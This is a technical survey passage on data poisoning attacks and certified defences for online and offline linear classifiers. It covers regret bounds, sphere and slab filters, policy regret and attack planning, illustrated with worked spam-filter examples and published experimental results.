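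Both works extend the method to rectangles in $p$ dimensions, where an example is positive if each of its $p$ features lies within a given range. Goel and colleagues' theorem gives errors of order $\sqrt{pT\log T}$, while Heinzler's more detailed proof gives $p\sqrt{T\log T}$. The larger bound appears to be the justified one, because a negative example can fall outside the rectangle in any of the $p$ dimensions, and each dimension can contribute up to $2\alpha$ examples that are open to attack. Goel and colleagues leave the question open for general classes with an unknown distribution.

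These guarantees cover attacks like the dictionary emails of Nelson and colleagues, but only if some function in the class labels all the mail correctly. They no longer hold if even one label is false. If spam starts at a score of 0.5 and the first report falsely marks a message with a score of 0.9 as valid, the learner rules out every threshold up to 0.9. It then classifies a spam message with a score of 0.6 as valid without abstaining, and once it sees the correct label, no threshold fits the data. Heinzler begins to relax this assumption by analysing thresholds with random label noise, but the noise is part of the data and the attacker still can't choose the labels.

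## How can regret give a worst-case bound for a filtering defence?

Steinhardt and colleagues study a defender who filters a complete dataset and then trains a single model offline. Before relying on a filter, the defender wants to know the worst loss that any attack could cause. Testing the filter against known attacks can't determine this loss, because someone may later invent a stronger attack.

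The bound comes from a game simulated on clean data. In each round, an attacker adds the example on which the current model has the highest loss, and an online learner updates the model. The game produces an attack and an approximate upper limit on the loss from any attack. The learner's regret bounds the gap between that limit and the loss caused by the attack the game produced.

In this analysis, $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so 30% poison means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, or 23% of the combined dataset.

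### Sphere and slab filters

Both filters use the centre of each class, which is the average of its examples. Let $\mu_y$ be the centre of the class with label $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ the centre of the other class. The sphere filter admits an example if it lies close enough to the centre for its label:

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y.$$

The slab filter measures distance from that centre only along the line joining the two centres:

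$$|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y.$$

The defender chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for instance so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

Suppose the positive centre is at $(2,0)$, the negative centre is at $(-2,0)$, and the thresholds are $r=3$ and $s=4$. The slab filter then admits positive examples whose first coordinate is between 1 and 3. A fake positive example at $(-1,0)$ passes the sphere filter even though it is much closer to the negative centre, and the slab filter rejects it. One at $(2,50)$ passes the slab filter but fails the sphere filter. Steinhardt and colleagues apply both filters together in their experiments. Wang and colleagues later tested slab filters on online learners.

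If the defender knows the true centres, poison can't shift the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$. Real defenders don't know them, but if an attack succeeds even against a filter that uses the true centres, there is little reason to trust one that uses estimates.

### From test loss to the minimax loss

Let $D_c$ be the $n$ clean examples, $D_p$ the $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones, and $L(w;S)$ the total loss of model $w$ on a set $S$. The defender cares about the trained model's test loss, which is its expected loss on new clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with a quantity that is easier to compute, in three steps.

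1. They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation, and it fails if the model overfits.
2. They add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter, still dividing the total by $n$. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the figure.
3. They suppose that the defender trains on all the clean examples, including those that the filter would remove. This is also an approximation, and it is reasonable only if the filter removes few important clean examples.

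After these steps, the attacker gains nothing from examples that the filter rejects. The worst case is the minimax loss

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}}\ \min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\ \frac1n L(w;D_c\cup D_p).$$

The attacker chooses the poison first, and the defender then picks the model with the lowest total loss on the combined data. Because of steps 1 and 3, $M$ is only an approximate upper bound on the test loss.

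### An upper bound from any model

$M$ is hard to compute directly because the attacker must choose a whole dataset while anticipating how the defender will train on it. The problem becomes easier if the defender must commit to a model before the attacker moves. This order can only help the attacker, so the resulting loss is at least $M$.

Against a fixed model, the attacker's best choice is to put all the poison on the single admissible example with the highest loss. The total loss is then

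$$U(w)=\frac1n L(w;D_c)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(w;x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Every model $w$ therefore gives a valid upper bound, $M\le U(w)$. For the hinge loss with sphere and slab filters, finding the worst example takes two small optimisation problems, one for each label.

Consider again the one-word filter that counts how often "prize" appears, with a weight in $[-1,1]$. The clean data are 1,000 spam messages that contain the word once, and the filter admits messages with up to four occurrences. With 300 fakes,

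$$U(w)=1+w+0.3\,(1+4|w|).$$

This is lowest at $w=0$, where it equals 1.3. An attack can come close to that limit. If all 300 fakes contain "prize" four times and are labelled "valid", their combined pull on the weight is 1,200, against 1,000 from the genuine messages. The trained weight is 0.25, and the average clean loss is 1.25, up from 0 without poison.

With 100 fakes, the lowest value of $U$ is 0.5, at $w=-1$. But 100 fakes have a combined pull of at most 400, so the weight stays at $-1$ and the clean loss is 0. The whole bound of 0.5 comes from the loss on the fakes, which step 2 added. The bound is therefore loose when the trained model does not fit the fakes.

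### The simulated game

The function $U$ is convex whenever the loss is convex, even if the feasible set is not. An online learner can therefore search for a low value of it. The game lasts $T=\varepsilon n$ rounds, one for each poisoned example. In round $t$, the attacker picks the admissible example $(x_t,y_t)$ with the highest loss under the current model $w_t$. The learner then takes a gradient step on

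$$f_t(w)=\frac1n L(w;D_c)+\varepsilon\,\ell(w;x_t,y_t).$$

At the end, the defender has a bound $U^*$, the lowest $U(w_t)$ of any round, and a candidate attack $D_p$ consisting of the examples the attacker picked. Let $\tilde w$ be the model that minimises the loss on the clean data and this attack together. Steinhardt and colleagues' Proposition 1 then states that

$$\frac1n L(\tilde w;D_c\cup D_p)\le M\le U^*
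\quad\text{and}\quad
U^*-\frac1n L(\tilde w;D_c\cup D_p)\le\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The first statement holds because $M$ is the worst case over all attacks, including this one, and $U(w)$ is at least $M$ for every model. The proof of the second is short:

1. The attacker picks the worst example for $w_t$, so $f_t(w_t)=U(w_t)$. The learner's average loss is therefore at least $U^*$.
2. For a fixed model $w$, the average of $f_t(w)$ is the average clean loss plus $\varepsilon/T$ times the total loss on the attack. Since $\varepsilon/T=1/n$, this equals $\frac1n L(w;D_c\cup D_p)$. The best fixed model in hindsight is therefore $\tilde w$.
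3. The average regret is the learner's average loss minus that of $\tilde w$, so it is at least $U^*-\frac1n L(\tilde w;D_c\cup D_p)$.

The duality gap is the difference between $U^*$ and the loss from the candidate attack. If it is small, the defender knows $M$ almost exactly. If regret is high, $U^*$ is still a valid upper bound on $M$, but it may be far above $M$.

In the one-word example with 300 fakes, suppose the learner runs OGD from a weight of 0 with a step size of 0.05. The attacker's choices settle into a cycle of 12 rounds, with 11 messages labelled "valid" and one labelled "spam", all containing "prize" four times. The average regret is 0.011. The candidate attack gives a training loss of 1.3, the same as $U^*$, so the actual gap is zero. OGD's general bound, $DG/\sqrt{T}$, guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.25, because $G$ is 2.2 and the game lasts 300 rounds.

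Steinhardt and colleagues use a variant of dual averaging, an algorithm that computes each model from the sum of all past gradients. Its average regret is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ with a suitable step size, and often of order $(\log T)/T$. After the game, the defender can also compute the duality gap directly instead of relying on the general bound.

### The experiments of 2017

Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the hinge loss on four datasets. MNIST 1 v 7 contains images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, represented by features from an existing neural network. The text datasets were the Enron spam emails and IMDB film reviews. The table gives the test error before and after the attacks.

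| Dataset | Clean examples | Features | Centres used by the filter | Poison | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 13,007 | 784 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 13,007 | 784 | poisoned | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | poisoned | 30% | 1% | 22% |

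The 4% figure is the highest error from any attack tested, and the certified limits are higher, at 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. On both datasets, the candidate attack nearly reached the upper bound on training loss, as Proposition 1 predicts. Except at small $\varepsilon$, the trained model fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly, so adding their loss in step 2 made little difference.

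The certified limits still depend on the approximations in steps 1 and 3. Steinhardt and colleagues justify step 1 with a theorem on how far training and test loss can differ. If examples have length at most $R$ and weights have length at most $\rho$, then with 95% confidence the difference is at most

$$\rho R\left(\sqrt{\frac4n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\right).$$

The hinge loss can reach zero only if $\rho R$ is at least 1. Even at that minimum, the allowance is about 0.03 for MNIST and 0.08 for Dogfish. On Dogfish, the theorem therefore permits an error in step 1 nearly as large as the certified loss. The low measured test errors are better evidence that the approximation was harmless.

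The text datasets were much easier to attack. Many words in IMDB are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. They enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart, so an attacker has many ways to stay inside it. The upper bounds for text were also looser. They allow fractional word counts, which real documents can't have, and the IMDB problem was too large for the solver to find even an approximately optimal attack with whole-number counts. The attack in the table came from a rounding method, so a stronger one may exist.

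Later attacks did more damage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested attacks against filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and other common signs of an anomaly. With 3% poisoned data, its attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Many older attacks, designed without defences in mind, failed against the same filters.

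Steinhardt and colleagues intended their bound for the design stage, because the calculation needs a dataset known to be clean. A defender can use the bound to compare filters on such a dataset, but it doesn't certify a model trained on data that may already contain poison.

### When the poison moves the filter

If the defender estimates the centres from poisoned data, the fakes can pull a centre towards themselves. Suppose a class has 100 clean examples with an average of 2, and the sphere filter has a radius of 3. If the attacker adds 60 fakes at the same position $z$, the estimated centre is

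$$\frac{100\times2+60z}{160}.$$

A fake passes the filter if it is within 3 of this estimate, so it can be up to 4.8 from the true centre. The 60 fakes amount to 30% poison if the other class also has 100 clean examples and the attacker adds no fakes to it.

Moving a centre also changes the line between the centres, which rotates the slab. In the MNIST attack, nearly all the poison was at one point. The poison rotated the slab far enough for that point to lie well beyond the centre of the opposite class. The attack raised the average test loss from 0.03 to 0.69.

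The guarantee weakens because the worst attack is harder to find. Against a fixed model, it is no longer a single repeated example, since some fakes may shift the filter so that others can pass. The attacker must choose all the poison jointly, which is a hard problem in general. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss and these two filters, Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct examples are enough, two from each class. An efficient algorithm finds the best positions for the four examples once their proportions are given. But they search over the proportions by random sampling, which may miss the worst ones, so the computed bound can be too low.

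The proof of Proposition 1 also fails, because mixing two admissible attacks can produce an inadmissible one. In the example above, 60 fakes at 6.8 all pass, and so do 60 fakes at $-2.8$. If the attacker puts 30 at each position, the pulls cancel and the estimated centre returns to 2. Every fake is 4.8 from that centre, so the filter rejects them all. The simulated game collects examples from different rounds, so the combined attack may not pass its own filter. Low regret no longer guarantees a small gap between the upper bound and an attack that works.

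Steinhardt and colleagues instead built a separate attack from each round and kept the best. This worked well in practice, but they had no guarantee on the gap. At up to 5% poison, their bound on the MNIST training loss was still only 0.12, so the filter appears adequate against small attacks.

### Low regret as a guarantee for the attacker

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, use regret to show that an attacker can steer training towards a chosen model. The victim again trains offline on clean and poisoned data together. The chosen model must be attainable, meaning that some dataset would produce it.

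They measure how far a model $w$ is from the target $v$ by the largest amount by which its loss exceeds the target's on any possible example. Let $J(w)$ be the victim's training objective on the clean data, including a penalty on large weights, and let $w_c$ be the model that minimises it. Suya and colleagues prove that some attack with at most $T$ poisoned examples brings the trained model within

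$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T+J(v)-J(w_c)}{\gamma T}$$

of the target. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the target and the penalty. (The theorem in the main text omits the penalty from $J$, but the proof includes it.)

Regret bounds apply because retraining after every new example is follow-the-leader, which has regret of order $\log T$ here because the penalty makes the loss strongly convex. The victim's model must therefore do nearly as well on the data as the attacker's target model. If the target fits the poisoned examples well and few other models do, the victim's model has to move towards the target. The distance between them then shrinks at a rate of order $(\log T)/T$, and the attacker needs fewer examples if the target already does well on the clean data.

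They also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples. For any alternative model $w$, an attack that produces $v$ exactly needs at least

$$\frac{J(v)-J(w)}{\max_{x,y}\bigl(\ell(w;x,y)-\ell(v;x,y)\bigr)+P(w)-P(v)}$$

examples, where $P$ is the penalty per example. The numerator is the advantage of $w$ over the target on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned example can do to offset it.

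In the one-word example without a penalty, a target weight of 0.25 has a total loss of 1,250 on the clean data, while the alternative $w=-1$ has a loss of 0. If messages can contain "prize" up to four times, each fake adds at most 5 more to the alternative's loss than to the target's, so the attack needs at least 250 fakes. If the filter allows only one occurrence per message, that difference is at most 1.25, and the attack needs at least 1,000. A filter can therefore greatly increase the number of fakes an attack needs without removing every fake.

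Suya and colleagues compared this lower bound with the number of poisoning examples their attacks used against linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. The bounds apply to the models the attacks produced, which were close to the original target models.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Test error after attack | Poisoned examples used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 v 7 | 13,007 | 5% | 1,737 | 874 |
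| MNIST 1 v 7 | 13,007 | 14% | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 10% | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 28% | 169 | 83 |
| Adult (one group) | 15,682 | 99.5% within the group | 1,866 | 1,667 |

The Adult dataset concerns personal income, and the attack made the classifier label nearly everyone in one low-income group as high-income. The attack used a number of examples within 12% of the lower bound, so no attack could have produced the same model with far fewer examples. On Dogfish, the attack used about twice the lower bound, so a more efficient attack may exist.

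None of these experiments included a defence. On Dogfish, 169 poisoned examples were enough to raise the error to 28%. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments with a filter that used the true centres, 540 poisoned examples raised it to at most 4%. The attacks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an accurate filter can greatly limit the error.

### Certifying linear classifiers in 2025 and 2026

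Recent work has made some certificates exact, mostly for small datasets or restricted attackers. The results below concern a fixed training set, whereas *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies learners against attackers who adapt as the model changes.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, bound the worst clean training loss directly, without adding the loss on the poison. Their attacker injects a fixed number of examples with labels set in advance and chooses only the features, and the defender uses no filter. They rewrite the problem so that its only non-convex terms are products of two variables. A general-purpose solver can then bound these products over smaller and smaller ranges.

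On eight datasets, this gave much tighter upper limits within an hour than the direct formulation, but it was still hard to prove that an attack was the worst possible. The limits also involve small numerical approximations. Attacks from a faster local search did considerable damage. On the Spambase email dataset, 5% poison lowered average test accuracy by 26 percentage points.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the poisoning, every gradient step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it gives the worst attack and an exact certificate for one starting model and one order of the data. The method achieved this for linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only for up to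 five label flips. For larger attacks, it still produced a valid but inexact bound.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels an attacker must change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give one test example the attacker's preferred label. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether fewer than a given number of changes is enough, so an efficient method for all datasets is unlikely.

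They therefore compute lower and upper bounds. On 11 of 15 datasets, the average lower bound was below one label, which certifies almost nothing for a typical test example. For census data with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 and the average upper bound was 2,542. A high number is not always reassuring, because the definition also counts the changes needed to make noisy data fit a linear rule.

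Exact certificates can scale if the defender accepts a more restricted model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses such strong regularisation that every training example receives the same coefficient, whatever the labels are. With two classes, the prediction is then a vote in which each training label is weighted by its example's similarity to the test example. The attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the most influential labels, so counting its flips gives an exact certificate. If 1,000 training examples are equally similar to a new message, with 700 labelled spam and 300 valid, an attacker has to flip 201 labels to change the prediction.

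They extended this to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, using a classifier effectively linear in features learned without labels. They could certify some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas an earlier method certified none beyond 500. The strong regularisation somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data, and the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can add examples or change their features.

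## What if the attacker reacts to the learner?

Regret compares the learner's loss with that of a fixed alternative on the examples that actually arrived. An attacker who watches the learner might have sent different examples if the learner had used that alternative.

Suppose a mail provider chooses each day between a loose and a strict rule for screening its training data. The strict rule discards some useful mail, which adds 0.1 to the filter's average loss on genuine messages. A spammer attacks whenever the provider used the loose rule the day before, and each attack adds 0.5 to that loss under either rule.

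| Rule on the previous day | Loss under the loose rule | Loss under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.1 |

The loose rule is better by 0.1 every day, so a learner with low regret ends up using it almost all the time. Over 1,000 days the learner loses about 500, and its regret is close to zero. If the provider had always used the strict rule, the spammer would never have attacked, and the total loss would have been 100.

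### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that accounts for such reactions. They write the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)$, because the adversary may respond to every choice so far. Policy regret against a fixed choice $u$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(u,\dots,u).$$

The second sum in ordinary regret uses $f_t(w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},u)$, the loss in an impossible situation where the adversary reacts to the learner's choices while the learner secretly plays $u$. In the screening example, always using the loose rule has an ordinary regret of zero but a policy regret of about 400. A learner can even lower its ordinary regret by provoking attacks that hurt every option equally, which only makes the alternatives look worse.

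No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner picks one of two filters at random in the first round. If it picks filter A, the adversary makes both filters wrong in every later round. If it picks filter B, both filters are always right. The learner's expected loss is $(T-1)/2$, while a learner that always used B would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is zero, because the two filters have the same loss in every round. The adversary can do this to any learner by punishing a first pick that it is likely to make. Arora, Dekel and Tewari state the result for bandit learners, which see only the loss of the option they picked, but seeing every loss would not help here.

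Low policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ choices. The learner holds each choice for a block of $\tau>m$ rounds and treats the block as a single round, so earlier choices affect only the first $m$ rounds of each block. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

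For Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, this bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. With ten options, a million rounds and $m=10$, blocks of 135 rounds give a bound of about 222,000, compared with 12,700 for ordinary regret.

Convex losses allow a better rate. *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) proves policy regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$, or $\log T$ with strong convexity. Gradient descent moves the model slowly, so the last few models are close to the current one. But the loss must change gradually with each past model, a condition that *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019) states explicitly. A spammer who switches tactics the moment a weight crosses zero breaks this condition. The method also requires the loss the learner would have had if it had used its current model throughout, which a spam filter can't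 observe.

Low policy regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret. In the screening example, a learner with low policy regret must use the strict rule nearly always, so its ordinary regret grows by 0.1 per day. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove with a different example that the two goals can be incompatible. They also show that the conflict disappears if both sides use low-regret algorithms whose choices change only slightly when a few moves are changed. Hedge and Exp3 meet this condition, but an attacker need not use an algorithm that does.

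### Clean regret against a reactive attacker

The objection is much weaker for clean regret. Suppose the genuine messages would have been the same whatever filter was in use. A fixed filter $u$ doesn't learn, so fake messages can't change its loss on genuine ones. The sum $\sum_{t\notin I}f_t(u)$ therefore equals the loss $u$ would have had on the genuine mail, even if the attacker would have sent different fakes against $u$.

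In the earlier attack with 9,000 genuine spam messages and 1,000 fakes, the learner's ordinary regret was only 45.5, because the comparator $u=-1$ lost 2,000 on the fakes. But a spammer would have had no reason to send fakes to a filter fixed at $-1$. Without fakes, the comparator would have lost nothing, so the learner's policy regret is 2,045.5. Its clean regret is close to this, at 2,001, and includes only the losses that matter to the provider.

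The bound $DG\sqrt{T}+kDG$ also holds when the attacker reacts to the learner, because its proof applies to every sequence of losses. For the same reason, regret on the true losses is still meaningful if the attacker alters genuine examples instead of adding fake ones.

In the screening example, the comparator is a fixed rule for training a filter. Its loss on genuine mail depends on the fakes, because they affect the filter the rule produces. Clean regret avoids the problem only when the comparator is a fixed model.

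It also fails if honest users respond to the model. Suppose nobody is attacking, and the one-word filter receives 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 valid ones, alternating and all containing "prize". OGD with a step size of 0.02 keeps the weight between $-0.02$ and 0 and loses 10,100 in total. On the same messages, $u=-1$ loses 10,000, so clean regret is 100. But if the filter had been fixed at $-1$, honest senders might have noticed that it blocked their mail and written "award" instead. Their messages would then have scored 0, with a loss of 1 each. The total loss would have been 5,000, which is 5,100 less than the learner's, even though clean regret is 100.

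*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) defines Stackelberg regret for this situation. This measure compares the learner with the best fixed classifier on the same sequence of people, who would have responded differently to that classifier. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) constructs a case where every learner with low ordinary regret has Stackelberg regret that grows linearly with $T$, and every learner with low Stackelberg regret has ordinary regret that grows linearly with $T$. If honest senders adapt their wording to a spam filter, the filter therefore needs a model of how they adapt, even if it can exclude every fake.

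### What an attacker gains by planning

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat poisoning as a control problem in which the attacker steers the learner. In each round the attacker sees the current model and a new genuine example, then alters the example. The attacker tries to minimise the total of two penalties over time, one for the size of the change and one for the model's distance from a target, with later penalties discounted.

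An attacker who reacts to the learner faces a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The state consists of the learner's model and the new example, and the action is the altered example. The attacker doesn't know the distribution of future examples but can estimate it from past ones. In one attack, the attacker plans up to 80 rounds ahead on a simulated future, carries out the first step, and then plans again. In another, the attacker trains a neural network in advance to choose the alterations.

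In a test on synthetic data, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, at $-1$ and 1, while the attacker tried to move the learner's estimates to $-3$ and 3. The costs over 500 rounds were as follows.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the current round's cost | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead | 1,265 |
| Uses a pre-trained network | 1,267 |
| Knows all future examples | 1,256 |

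The short-sighted attacker also reacts to the current model, but achieves only 11% of the possible saving. It makes small changes because large ones aren't worthwhile within a single round. The planning attackers make large changes early to move the estimates quickly, and then need only small changes to hold the estimates in place.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ten real datasets, an attacker who planned ahead matched one who knew all the future data on the seven datasets where it could plan far enough ahead. Wang and Chaudhuri's assumption that the attacker knows the whole stream may therefore exaggerate the attacker's power less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans but can't see the model, so their results measure the value of planning but not of observing the model.

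They also bound what the attacker loses by estimating the distribution. If the estimate differs from the truth by $\Delta$ in total, the extra cost is at most $\gamma C\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the largest cost in one round and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With their $\gamma=0.99$, this is $9{,}900\,C\Delta$, but no attacker's cost can exceed $100\,C$, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.01. The attacks still did well with 1,000 examples collected beforehand.

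This attacker may alter every example, so a regret bound can be informative only if its $k$ measures the total size of the alterations.

### A certificate for the long run

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of process to bound the damage from any attacker. In each round, the learner receives a poisoned example with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise an independent draw from the clean distribution. The attacker sees the learner's whole history and may choose any poisoned example $z$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}$, aiming to maximise the long-run average of some loss $\ell(w_t)$, such as the model's expected error on clean data.

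Finding the worst attack exactly is an infinite-dimensional linear programme. An upper bound is easier, because any function $\lambda$ of the model gives one:

$$\text{average loss}\le B=\max_{w,\;z\in\mathcal{A}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(w')]+\ell(w)-\lambda(w)\Bigr),$$

where $w'$ is the model after one update from $w$. In the terms of linear programming, $\lambda$ is a dual function. The bound can be checked without that theory. By the definition of $B$, in every round

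$$\ell(w_t)\le B+\lambda(w_t)-\mathbb{E}[\lambda(w_{t+1})].$$

When we sum over the rounds and take expectations, the intermediate values of $\lambda$ cancel. If $\lambda$ is bounded, the remaining terms divided by $T$ go to zero as $T$ grows. The squared distance to the comparator plays the same role in the OGD proof.

For example, suppose clean readings are 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, so their mean is 0. With probability 5%, the attacker supplies a reading between $-3$ and 3 instead. The learner moves 1% of the way towards each reading, and $\ell(w)=w^2$ is its squared error. Take $\lambda(w)=84w^2$. The worst poison is 3 if $w$ is positive and $-3$ if it is negative, and the expression to maximise becomes

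$$-0.672\,w^2+0.249\,|w|+0.012.$$

Its maximum is 0.035, so no attacker can keep the average squared error above that value. An attacker who always sends 3 causes an error of 0.029, so the certificate is nearly tight. Without poison the error would be 0.005.

Bose and colleagues apply the method to estimating means in 20 dimensions, where they find the best quadratic $\lambda$ by solving a convex optimisation problem. Their defence adds random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on 10 normal distributions and tested it on 50 others, where the error was much lower than with no defence. The noise can't improve the worst case, because an attacker who can see the updates can proceed as if the noise were absent, and independent noise with mean zero then only adds to the squared error. The improvement probably reflects the particular attack they simulated.

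The certificate for linear classification applies to gradient descent on the hinge loss with a penalty of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\|w\|^2$, which keeps the weights within a distance $1/\sigma$ of zero. The kink in the hinge loss makes the maximisation harder, so the certificate uses an easier problem whose maximum is at least as large. The bound remains valid but can be loose.

They tested this on pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30 features per image and 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. To choose the step size and penalty for telling 1s from 7s, they computed certificates on other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. The test loss always stayed below the certificate under three attacks, two based on gradients and one on flipped labels. They also tested a linear model that predicts how helpful people find a chatbot's answers. Badly chosen settings for that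 model had high certificates and were more vulnerable to the attacks.

### The certificate and the regret bound

The two guarantees make different assumptions about the same kind of learner.

| | Clean regret bound | Certificate of Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | Any sequence | Independent draws from a known distribution |
| Timing of poison | Any $k$ rounds | Random, with probability $\varepsilon$ |
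| Limit on poison | Gradient norm | A fixed set of examples |
| Learner | OGD and similar algorithms | Any fixed update rule, if the maximum can be bounded |
| Result | Total clean loss relative to any $u$ | Long-run average loss of the current model |

The learner in the one-dimensional example runs OGD on the loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$, so both guarantees apply. With $D=G=6$ and a step size of 0.01, the general regret argument bounds the long-run clean regret by about 2 per round. The certificate bounds the excess loss by half the squared error, or 0.0175, which is more than a hundred times smaller.

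Most of this advantage comes from the random timing. If the attacker could send 500 fakes in a row, they would move the estimate almost to 3, giving a squared error of about 9. The certificate's assumptions make such a burst practically impossible, while the regret bound still holds when one occurs. Random timing may be a plausible assumption for a provider facing a few malicious accounts among many, but it fails if a spammer can choose when to file reports.

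Unlike a regret bound, the certificate also requires the clean distribution, which an online learner rarely knows. Bose and colleagues therefore use it to choose settings on related datasets before deployment. Like the bound from Steinhardt and colleagues' simulated game, it is mainly a design tool.

### Learning which defence to use

A defender can also adapt by tuning its defence with a low-regret algorithm. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study this for a program that learns to act from rewards. In each round, an attacker alters the rewards to make a chosen behaviour look best. The defender sees the altered rewards, picks one of $N$ settings for its defence, and then learns how well the resulting behaviour scored on the true rewards.

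If the defender uses Exp3 to pick the setting, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, even if the true rewards change arbitrarily. Seeing the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round can't reduce the dependence on $T$ below $\sqrt{T}$. But if the true rewards are independent draws from one distribution, a defender with that information can achieve expected regret of order $\log T$ if the attacker's setting is fixed, and about $T^{1/4}$ if the attacker uses Hedge.

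Defenders that ignore the altered rewards, or don't know which method the attacker uses, can have regret that grows linearly with $T$. In a simulated navigation task with 20 possible settings, Exp3's regret levelled off within 10,000 rounds, while a fixed middle setting had linear regret. Running Exp3 directly on the 512 possible behaviours was much slower because it had many more options to try.

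Nika and colleagues call their measure stronger than standard regret because it compares the defender with one who uses the best fixed setting and sees each round's altered rewards before acting. But the measure still evaluates that setting against the attacks that actually occurred. The attacker adapts to the defender's choices, so a different fixed setting could have led to different attacks. As with the loose and strict screening rules, low regret doesn't show that the defender found the setting that would have worked best if used throughout. Nika and colleagues suggest studying a game in which the attacker responds to a setting the defender has already chosen.

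### How often the attacker strikes

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a learner that trains on one batch of data after another, with a penalty for moving far from its previous model. The attacker knows the current model and batch, and may poison $K$ of the $T$ batches. The outcome depends on $K$, the size of the changes, and whether the changes have a non-zero average, which Hu and Duan call a shift.

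| Batches poisoned | Size of each attack | Shifted? | Final squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Bounded | Yes | Need not vanish |
| A fixed share | Grows at least like $T$ | Either | Need not vanish |
| A fixed number $K$ | Unlimited | Either | Order $K^2/T$ |
| A fixed share | Bounded | No | Order $1/T$ in a special case |

In the proof for the shifted attack in the first row, the attacker adds the same amount to every response in every batch. The learner then converges to the shifted answer, and no penalty can prevent this. Because no batch is clean, the proof does not show what share of poisoned batches a learner could tolerate. The earlier example of two streams that look the same is more informative, because it shows a lasting error at any share of poisoned batches.

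When only $K$ batches are poisoned, the learner can look for sudden changes. But a large update could come from either a poisoned batch or a clean one that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates into a score that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is too high, the learner discards both updates.

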